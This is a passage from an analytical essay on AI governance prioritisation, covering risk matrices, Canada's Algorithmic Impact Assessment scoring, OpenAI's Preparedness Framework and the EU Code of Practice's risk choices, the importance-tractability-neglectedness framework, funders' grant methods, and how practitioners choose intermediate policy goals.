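Defenders of matrices tend to accept much of this. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, repeats Cox's list of limitations and warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. But Talbot finds matrices very effective for presenting complicated information concisely and getting timely results from a workshop. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* recommends starting with a simple matrix or screening tool and adapting it over time. Each risk level should lead to fixed requirements, such as documentation, human review or executive approval, and examples from past cases should help teams apply the levels consistently. The main benefit is that staff no longer spend as much effort on a tool that suggests training materials as on one that influences legal decisions.

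This is a reasonable defence of matrices for coarse sorting. Cox's results are a stronger objection to using them for ranking, which a practitioner with room for three projects needs to do. A partial fix is to design the grid so that every risk in its top category has a larger expected harm than every risk in its bottom category. Eight to Late discusses this condition as "weak consistency". Users can then trust the difference between top and bottom, but should estimate expected harm directly for the risks in between.

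Matrices are also easy to manipulate. A manager who lowers the probability of risk A from 0.21 to 0.19 halves its score, from 8 to 4, and nobody could show that the new estimate is wrong. Splitting a risk also works. If the pricing model in risk B serves two regions, its owner can enter two risks with a probability of 0.195 each, and both will score 3.

### Canada's points questionnaire

With a points questionnaire, staff answer many smaller questions about a system instead of estimating likelihood or severity directly. Each answer carries points, and the total determines how much scrutiny the system gets. One of the best-documented examples is the Canadian federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as those on benefits or permits. They complete it at the start of design and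 again before the system goes into use, and then publish the result.

According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version described by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 and 34. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
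|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions, on topics such as consultation, data quality, appeals and privacy, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score, and one that earns less deducts nothing.

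The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these requirements, among others:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | 0% to 25% | None | May be automated | None |
| II (moderate) | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | May be automated | None |
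| III (high) | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | By a human | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76% to 100% | At least two experts | By a human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II, a department must also tell people that it uses an automated system and give anyone it refuses an explanation. At Level I, it only has to publish a general explanation. Staff training becomes more demanding with each level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed adding duties at Level I, including public notice, basic training and sign-off by a senior official.

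Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points accumulate. Canada's employment insurance programme has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives, and many recalculations change nothing. The department built a model that predicts whether a recalculation will raise, lower or not change a claimant's benefit, so that officers can close the cases with no change and work on the others. The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. Data questions accounted for 18 points: 4 for using personal information, 4 for combining several sources, 4 for connecting to other computer systems, and 6 for smaller items. The department rated the effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and on the environment, as "little to no impact", which added one point each. The other 7 points came from the type of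 decision, the degree of automation, how lasting and reversible the effects would be, and the consequences of not using the system.

The result depended on a few judgements. The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients, people claiming unemployment benefits, were particularly vulnerable, and "no" when asked whether the stakes were very high. It may have had good reasons. In a closely related assessment of a one-time model for old, inactive claims, Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that a person wrongly denied an increase would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. But $300 can matter a lot to someone out of work, and another official could reasonably have answered "yes".

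That related assessment also shows how unstable the levels can be. It used an earlier version of the questionnaire and scored only 27 points but came out at Level II, probably because that version had fewer questions and a lower maximum, so 27 points were a larger share of it. Some answers also differed, although the same official completed both forms. In the first, the official said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points, and answered "no" to the question about connecting to other computer systems, which carries 4 points. In the second, the official gave the opposite answer to both questions. The two systems did somewhat different jobs, so these differences need not be inconsistencies. Still, the one-time model for inactive claims needed an outside expert's review and the broader system did not.

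### What the points miss

Adding points lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both impact and type of decision would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. Unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere, it would stay in Level II, where it is allowed to decide without a human. The data questions together carry more weight than the questions about harm, and a simple system working from one clean database could do severe damage despite a modest score. Most systems that can seriously hurt people probably also collect points for their data or algorithm.

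Departments that know less can also score lower, because the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A team that has never examined how long the effects of a wrong decision last would record them as brief. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes an "unsure" option for whether the training data represents the people served and whether it contains biases, which is an improvement if choosing "unsure" raises the score.

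The mitigation rule encourages a different kind of gaming. A department with 61 of the 77 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets 15%. The deduction lowers the score of a project with 49 risk points from 29% to just under 25%, which moves it from Level II to Level I. If that project has 61 mitigation points, its staff have a strong reason to find one more, perhaps by adding a document that changes little for the public.

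Publication and expert review should discourage the worst abuses, and departments may have to supply evidence for their answers. But expert review starts at Level II, so a project that wrongly scores itself at Level I avoids the reviewer most likely to notice the error. The questionnaire also covers only one system at a time. If three departments' systems each treat the same person slightly unfairly, none of the three assessments would show a serious problem.

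The government has changed the instrument repeatedly, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls it a work in progress. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists scope, the review schedule and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. Some revisions replace questions of opinion with questions of fact, whose answers an outsider can check more easily. The 2025 list drops the questions about "particularly vulnerable" clients and "very high" stakes. It asks whether the programme serves equity-denied groups, meaning people who face systemic barriers, and whether anyone has raised concerns about harms from the existing service.

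### Replacing ratings with verifiable facts

Murphy and Matthews (2026) take this idea further in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, which they presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They are concerned that teams who want to launch a product tend to underestimate its risks, because a high rating means delay or extra cost. They propose that the team record 64 observable factors about the system and the organisation, in seven categories such as data, security and outside suppliers.

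For example, a team judging how likely a system is to treat groups unfairly would check whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is, and what past incidents show. It would judge the impact by how many people the system affects and how hard a mistake would be to correct. An executive or auditor could later ask for the evidence behind each answer.

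The factors then feed into a conventional score:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Likelihood, impact and control effectiveness each run from 1 to 5. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. In Murphy and Matthews' example, a system that could expose sensitive data has many users, and its data is very sensitive and very valuable. Those three factors raise its impact to at least 4. With an impact of 4, a likelihood of 3 and a control effectiveness of 2, which gives a multiplier of 0.6, the score would be 4 × 3 × 0.6 = 7.2.

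This should make careless or dishonest ratings easier to catch, but the formula still multiplies band numbers, so it has the same ordering problems as the risk matrix. Every factor also counts equally, and a fifth or sixth factor makes no difference once a rating has reached 5. The term for controls is a bigger weakness. A team that rates its safeguards 5 out of 5 gets a risk score of zero, even if likelihood and impact are both at their maximum. Murphy and Matthews break likelihood and impact down into facts but leave control effectiveness, the number an optimistic team would most like to raise, mainly to expert judgement.

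Verifiable facts can mislead too. One proposed likelihood factor is how often security incidents occur, but a company with poor monitoring will record few of them. The term "very sensitive data" still needs a definition. The list is designed for organisations outside the technology industry that use AI in their own work, so it offers little help to a foundation or policy group comparing risks to society.

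Murphy and Matthews report no test of the framework. They write that it needs validation in a range of organisations, and that it is not yet known whether it reduces incidents or improves decisions. A first trial could take fairly little effort. Several teams would rate the same systems with and without the 64 factors, to see whether the factors brought their ratings closer together. Showing that the ratings predict harm would take much longer.

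### OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk

A screening rule sets conditions that a risk must meet to get full attention, without adding up a total score. A risk that fails one condition is excluded, even if it easily meets the others. This suits an organisation when treating each risk fully takes a lot of resources. For example, AI developers spend weeks testing a new model for a single dangerous ability, and cannot do that for all 24 risks in the MIT repository.

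OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability of models to act autonomously. A revision in April 2025 set five conditions for tracking a capability:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
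- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

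The three areas that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI defined "high" and "critical" capability levels. A model that reaches the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level needs them during development as well.

The revision dropped persuasion from the tracked list. OpenAI said it would handle that risk by other means, including its usage rules on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "research categories", along with several forms of autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI studies these areas but sets no equivalent thresholds for them. The revision also removed the "low" and "medium" levels of the 2023 version.

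The conditions favour sudden disasters that a laboratory can test for. Power centralisation was among the MIT panel's five most severe risks, and its effects might well be irreversible. But the danger depends on who controls AI systems and what rivals and governments do, so no test of a single model could measure it well. A slow loss of trust in what people see and read would probably fail the measurability condition and the last one. The conditions may be sensible for a company deciding when a model is safe to release, since a test result gives it something to act on. A policy organisation that used the same list would neglect the risks that developers are worst placed to deal with.

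A company that writes its own screening rule also chooses the tests, and weak tests will find less capability than a determined attacker could draw out of the model. The company can also change the rule. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, when it has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

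### How the EU Code chose four risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers who sign the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The independent experts who drafted the chapter started from five broad types of risk in the Act: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then considered whether a risk was specific to the most capable models, whether it could significantly affect the EU market, and whether it could spread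 widely through products that other companies build on a model. They treated speed, irreversibility and the potential to set off further harms as additional reasons to include a risk. They also considered other countries' approaches.

These criteria need more interpretation than OpenAI's, and the list of systemic risks changed during drafting. The second draft, in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final Code still requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, but each developer decides whether such a risk from its own model is systemic. A developer that doesn't want to assess discrimination in depth can argue that the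 problem arises in a particular employer's hiring tool, not in the underlying model.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Three months later, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice made manipulation one of its four mandatory risks. OpenAI signed the Code, so it committed to assessing a risk its own criteria had excluded. The evidence about persuasive AI had hardly changed in between, but the criteria differed. OpenAI required a harm to be sudden or irreversible, while the Code's drafters decided that speed and irreversibility could strengthen the case for including a risk but weren't essential.

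The threshold for computing power is easier to verify than any of these criteria, but it is also easier to avoid. A developer can keep a training run just below 10²⁵ operations, and each year better methods let smaller runs produce more capable models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but its staff must first find time to examine it.

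## Estimating what more work would achieve

Severity ratings, matrix scores and lists of tracked risks all describe the problem. A practitioner allocating a year of staff time also needs to know the marginal value of that work, which is the good done by one more unit of it. Marginal value can be low for a very large risk, because the people already working on it have probably taken the most useful opportunities, while a smaller risk may still have easy ones left.

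### The three ratios

Marginal value is hard to estimate directly, so funders and career advisers often split it into three parts. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good, Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 to help a funder choose causes. In late 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the three factors into ratios:

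- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done ÷ extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value.

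In a hypothetical example, problems X and Y are equally tractable. X is five times as important, but 100 people already work on it, compared with five on Y.

| | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000 | 200 |
| People already working on it | 100 | 5 |
| Good done per 1% solved | 10 | 2 |
| % solved per 1% more people | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| % more people per extra person | 1 | 20 |
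| Good done per extra person-year | 0.5 | 2.0 |

An extra person does four times as much good on Y, because one newcomer adds 20% to its workforce and only 1% to X's.

### When the smaller problem stops being the better choice

Y's advantage shrinks as people join it. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem. If S is the value of solving the problem, k its tractability and R the number of people working on it, then

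total good done = S × k × ln(R) + a constant

marginal value = S × k ÷ R

With k = 0.05, doubling the number of people working on either problem solves about 3.5% of it. An extra person on Y does 10 ÷ R units of good, where R is the number of people already working on it. This falls to 0.5, the same as for X, when R reaches 20. Fifteen newcomers would do about 13.9 units of good if they all joined Y, compared with 7.0 if they all joined X. Once they had joined Y, one more person would do the same amount of good on either problem.

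At that point X, which is five times as important as Y, also has five times as many people. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a whole field should divide its effort in proportion to the size of the problems. The ISO advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm is therefore reasonable for the field as a whole. A single organisation that followed it would put most of its time into X, although X already has more than its share of people.

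### How much depends on the curve

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Part 4* that returns are logarithmic in areas that contain many different problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of related policy changes. People solve the easier problems first, and the remaining ones take more work. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. A study cited in the essay counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones.

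That difference is enough to reverse the order of X and Y. A more general formula divides the value of the problem by R raised to some power. A power of 1 gives logarithmic returns, and a power of 0.5 gives square-root returns. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 to model grants by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, though Open Philanthropy later described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. X has 20 times as many people as Y. With a power of 0.375, that alone would make an extra person about a third as useful on X as on Y, but X would still be the better choice because its problem is five times as large. Y is better only if the power is above about 0.54, and nobody has measured the power for AI governance.

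*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the general point that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that extra money does more good in a neglected area.

Tractability is just as uncertain. If Y were a quarter as tractable as X, its advantage would disappear, and few people could estimate tractability to within a factor of four. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times the value. It treats a gap of three points or less, about a factor of 30, as a close call, and X and Y are just over one point apart.

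The result also depends on how broadly the analyst defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, and that a motivated person can exploit this. If X contains a subproblem worth 100 units that only two people work on, that subproblem has a marginal value of 2.5 and beats Y. An advocate for X could present only that subproblem, and an advocate for Y could respond by dividing Y too. Comparisons are fairer when analysts fix the scope of every problem before scoring any of them.

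### The factors are not independent

Tractability in this framework means the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in work would solve, which usually depends on how much work people have already done. Someone who calls a problem tractable because nobody has tried the obvious solutions, and also scores it highly for neglectedness, counts the same advantage twice. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects to the definitions of both factors and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The arithmetic also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because adding the first person is an infinite percentage increase.

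Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed an alternative measure called leverage, which merges the two factors. Pablo (2022) defines it as the percentage of a problem solved per extra person or dollar. An analyst estimates directly what one more person could do, using the number of people already working on the problem as evidence. Leverage also works when returns are constant or increasing.

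Defenders of the original version can reply that the product is correct by definition, however its factors are related, as long as each is estimated for the same problem at the same level of resources. Estimating the factors separately also makes people look up how much work is already under way. This is useful for a policy organisation because it can find out who else is drafting an incident-reporting law in a week of phone calls, while estimating the law's effect on catastrophes is much harder.

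Counting the existing work still requires some judgement, because privacy lawyers, cybersecurity firms and competition authorities all affect AI risks without thinking of themselves as part of the field. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who deliberately work on the problem, and lowers the tractability score if others are doing much of the useful work indirectly. It also suggests considering how much attention a problem will get in future. If other groups would win the incident-reporting law two years later anyway, the campaign's benefit is having the law two years earlier, plus any improvement in its text.

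### When neglect is a warning

A problem may have few people working on it because capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. 80,000 Hours therefore says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others ignore the problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to slow.

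Some problems are neglected for bad reasons. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy looks for problems whose victims have little influence over markets or elections, such as people in poor countries or potential migrants. The main example is lead poisoning, which causes roughly as many deaths as HIV/AIDS, mostly outside rich countries, but received only about $10–15 million a year from donors. Lead poisoning could also be reduced. In Bangladesh, researchers and the government tested turmeric in markets and fined sellers who coloured it with a lead compound, and the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

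In AI governance, future generations and people in countries without AI companies are plausibly victims of the same kind. But a proposal may also be neglected because no legislature has the power to adopt it, or because an earlier campaign failed. Before treating neglect as an opportunity, a practitioner should find out whether anyone has worked on the proposal and, if so, why they stopped.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that someone who prefers a smaller, more crowded cause to a larger, neglected one must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second. This helps identify where people disagree, though many proposals in AI governance may realistically lack a feasible plan. A hundredfold range in tractability is also wide enough to overturn most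 comparisons.

### Thresholds and harmful work

Political work often achieves nothing until it passes a threshold, such as a majority in a legislature, so two campaigns that each have half the necessary support may both fail. Under the formula for logarithmic returns, each would count as a substantial gain. But campaigners rarely know where the threshold is, so each extra month of work adds some chance of crossing it. 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. It also thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area, which suggests using the formula to choose an area and a different calculation to decide how many staff a campaign needs.

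Work can also make a problem worse. A badly drafted law may block a better one, and practitioners disagree about whether some popular goals help at all. When work does harm, k in the formula is negative, and each additional person does more damage where fewer others work. With k = −0.05, the next person to join Y would do 2 units of harm, compared with 0.5 on X. This seems plausible, because the first group to bring an issue to legislators can shape how they see it for years, with nobody else to correct a mistake. The lowest tractability score in 80,000 Hours' table still represents a small improvement, so anyone who uses the table has to consider harm separately.

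### Dafoe's case for the field

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, applied this kind of reasoning to AI governance as a whole. He expected advances in AI to be among the most consequential developments of the coming decades and described AI governance as new and "relatively neglected".

Dafoe's argument about tractability was less direct. He predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. The attempts to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 depended on personalities, technical details and bargains that nobody could have foreseen. Early work could still give people the knowledge, credibility and connections to help when the decisions came. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from such effects and the rest from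 its written answers.

If that is right, an estimate based on the problems a project would solve leaves out most of its value, and a project on a minor topic may be worthwhile for the people it trains. But the 80% was a personal estimate, and almost any project can claim to build the field. Dafoe also expected the written product to matter more once specific problems became urgent. Many have become urgent by late 2026. For example, an official who has to apply the EU's AI Act next month needs a usable text more than a promising junior researcher.

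Dafoe wanted a broad portfolio because it was unclear whether the greatest danger would come from a single superintelligent system, from many interacting systems, or from the effects of ordinary AI on war, work and politics. He acknowledged that this made priorities harder to set, because giving some weight to most topics raises many more questions than ruling most of them out.

The claim that AI governance is neglected is weaker now than in 2020 because the field has grown, and much of that growth is visible in grants. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received a two-year grant of $11.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. In Europe, 17 foundations pool money in a fund that supported 60 organisations and awarded €3.5 million in 2025 (European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*). Governments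 and companies have also hired staff for work that hardly existed in 2020.

Growth has been uneven, so the average is a poor guide to any particular topic. *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research questions by Barnard and Robertson, shows how the reasoning works within the field. In it, Barnard advised people worried about existential risk to give less attention to AI misuse, partly because national security agencies had begun to work on it and would probably handle it well. This is compatible with the MIT panel's high rating for weapons and cyberattacks, because a risk can be severe and still have enough capable people working on it. But the advice assumes that the agencies are competent and share the practitioner's aims, and Barnard, who had less than a year's experience as an independent researcher, offered little evidence for that. A topic can also attract large grants and still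 be neglected by one audience, as misalignment was by the US state committees.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses AI governance grants

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it now advises many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Its most explicit method comes from its global health work. Oehlsen writes that staff aim to equalise marginal returns by moving money towards whichever area does more good per dollar, until the last dollar in each does about the same. They make a grant only if they expect it to exceed a minimum return, the "bar", and otherwise save the money for something better. In 2021 the bar was 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, equivalent to one extra year of healthy life per $100.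 For unfamiliar causes, staff use importance, neglectedness and tractability as rough substitutes for that calculation. Oehlsen writes that tractability is usually the hardest to assess, because many causes fall into a vague middle range, and that the method may undervalue work with a chance of transforming a problem.

Nobody can yet calculate healthy years per dollar for a think tank that works on model audits. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance therefore asked for judgement. It covered six subjects: technical governance tools, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Projects without major relevance to global catastrophe were out of scope. Staff assessed applications as a whole, considering among other things:

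- whether the project had a plausible way of making a catastrophe less likely or less severe;
- the applicant's track record and judgement under uncertainty;
- whether the applicant had identified the most important ways the project could fail or do harm, without listing every conceivable one;
- whether the budget was reasonable, including the time the project would take from other people.

The funder did not fix the number of grants. It intended to support everything above its "general funding bar", but gave no figure for that bar. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed once there was evidence of success. Organisations that wanted unrestricted money had to meet a higher standard.

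The criteria do not include neglectedness, perhaps because the funder already considered it when choosing the field. An applicant also could not tell from the list whether one project would beat another. The criteria mostly help staff judge whether a team is likely to succeed at something useful, which is probably easier than judging the size of the effect.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it expected its AI governance funding to keep growing but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. A funder running an open call can only choose among the projects people propose, and the most neglected problems may attract no applicants. In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), which invites founders to take on unsolved AI safety problems "that no one owns".

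Coefficient Giving's spending has grown quickly. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives totals for technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. These figures do not show how much goes to governance.

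If all funding for that work had grown sixfold and returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar would now do one sixth as much good as in 2024, unless something else had changed. Coefficient Giving argues that much else has changed. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, sees more promising projects than before, and expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money they receive today worth more than the same money in two years. These are reasonable grounds for spending faster, but a funder whose budget is growing quickly also has an incentive to find them convincing.

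The procedure has also changed, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. One initial grant of $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation, and most of the organisation's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Faster approval saves everyone time, but fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

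Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, and it names staff time as the main limit on what it achieves. If grantmakers' hours are the scarcest resource, the formula should measure the good a grant does per hour of investigation rather than per dollar. A $20 million grant may take little more time to investigate than a $200,000 one, so a small project could do more good per dollar and still be turned down. Small policy groups may therefore do better with other funders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for example, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a pooled fund whose staff also consider whether a project would find money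 elsewhere, which is a direct test of neglectedness.

All these estimates depend on how much money arrives later. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic had done so by November, when Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that several major donors had much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash would leave many topics short of money at once, including some that now look crowded.

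## Choosing policy goals when strategy is disputed

A policy group or funder that has picked a risk to work on still has to decide what to ask for. "Reduce the danger from misaligned AI" is too vague to plan a year's work around, and one amendment to a bill may be too narrow to justify that much work. Practitioners therefore look for intermediate goals, which are specific, achievable changes that they expect to reduce a larger risk. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, places such goals between a broad aim and a particular project. It compares them to goals in global health and development, such as better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa.

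### Five checks on a goal

The invented five-person organisation could campaign for the law on reporting serious AI incidents, one of its five options. Before committing to it, the staff can ask five questions.

**Would success reduce the risk?** An incident-reporting law reduces risk only if developers notice and report incidents, the authority understands the reports, it acts on them, and its action prevents harm. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that all four happen is about 24%. Which step looks weakest depends on what people assume about AI. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts these assumptions into technical ones (such as how fast AI will improve), ones about who will build the most advanced systems, and ones about when and how rules can work. Someone who expects three large companies to build all the dangerous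 systems will value a reporting duty more than someone who expects thousands of people to run such systems at home.

**Could the policy backfire?** *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical needs of AI governance, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could burden research and favour large companies without making products safe. A duty to report incidents might also discourage developers from looking for them.

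**Who could adopt it?** Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. When its staff presented their model bill, people often asked which department should run the proposed new office. NIST seemed an obvious candidate, but it doesn't regulate, and the staff learned that it had no interest in hosting enforcement. Green-Lowe notes that a literature review would not have revealed that lack of interest. The staff settled on a new office in the Commerce Department.

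**Is it ready?** Legislators are busy, and Green-Lowe found that congressional staff respond better to a finished proposal than to a list of considerations. A useful bill can be three pages long. A detailed paper can also work if it names the responsible office, the budget and the number of staff.

**Is a policy window open?** A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can pass because attention, a ready solution and political will coincide. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea in the 1980s. Practitioners can rarely open a window themselves, but they can have a proposal drafted before one opens. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled people at a summit in February 2026, wanted to lay the groundwork now for a good response to a serious but survivable AI crisis, because they thought events afterwards would depend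 heavily on what people had prepared. This seems plausible, although rival proposals can also pass during a window, and a text written three years before a crisis may be out of date by the time it is needed.

Practitioners can often find out in a few weeks of phone calls who could adopt a proposal and whether anyone has drafted it. Finding out whether the proposal would help at all if adopted is much harder, and specialists have disagreed about that for years.

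### Muehlhauser's account of the problem

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a personal account of why the funder struggled to spend money well in this field. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world shared its longtermist outlook, which gives great weight to how the distant future goes, and that far fewer of them had the skills for AI governance. Most grants therefore went to people with other motives, which was a problem because the funder did not know which goals to pay them to pursue.

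Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with experienced people and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They could not agree whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. There may have been less agreement than a few years earlier. Funding research on the question was also difficult, because it was hard to define projects that would be useful to longtermists but that researchers who weren't longtermists could carry out.

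The funder spent money without requiring a consensus first, though Muehlhauser thought the lack of one reflected real uncertainty. It supported a few goals it considered clearly good, such as some lines of technical safety research. It also paid for strategy research, scholarships, professional networks, and training for people who might later have influence.

Muehlhauser's advice to individuals followed the same logic. They should choose projects and jobs partly for what they would learn, and build credibility over many years in places where important decisions might be made. That would put them in position for what Muehlhauser called "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. Muehlhauser thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century. Muehlhauser was more cautious about people trying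 to work out the right goals directly, since several had tried without much success. Anyone who wanted to do this work should first study widely and work in a government or a leading AI company, or else take on a narrow question from someone with that background.

One reader replied that hardly anybody seemed to have tried, and said they would have expected attempts to produce published lists of goals, scenario exercises and comparisons of strategies. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of unpublished work existed but had usually failed to convince people who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. If so, more analysis of the same kind would probably not settle much. But outsiders cannot criticise or improve work they never see, so the failure of this private work is weak evidence that the question is intractable.

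### Asking the specialists

Open Philanthropy commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey the field. In October and November 2022, it sent questions to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals and suggested others. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage very powerful AI and get lasting good outcomes. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

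Rethink Priorities at first gave a summary of the answers to people who requested it. It later let anyone with the link open the summary, but readers must still follow a policy on sharing its contents. Practitioners can use the results to inform their own choices, but they can't easily cite them to a sceptical board as evidence that specialists support a goal.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a survey can find good goals. Wentworth thinks people should start from the outcome they want, such as surviving the development of AI, and reason backwards to the obstacles. They should attack the resulting ideas and gather thorough information about the available options. The point is to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had considered. Wentworth accepts that surveys are useful for letting everyone know what everyone thinks.

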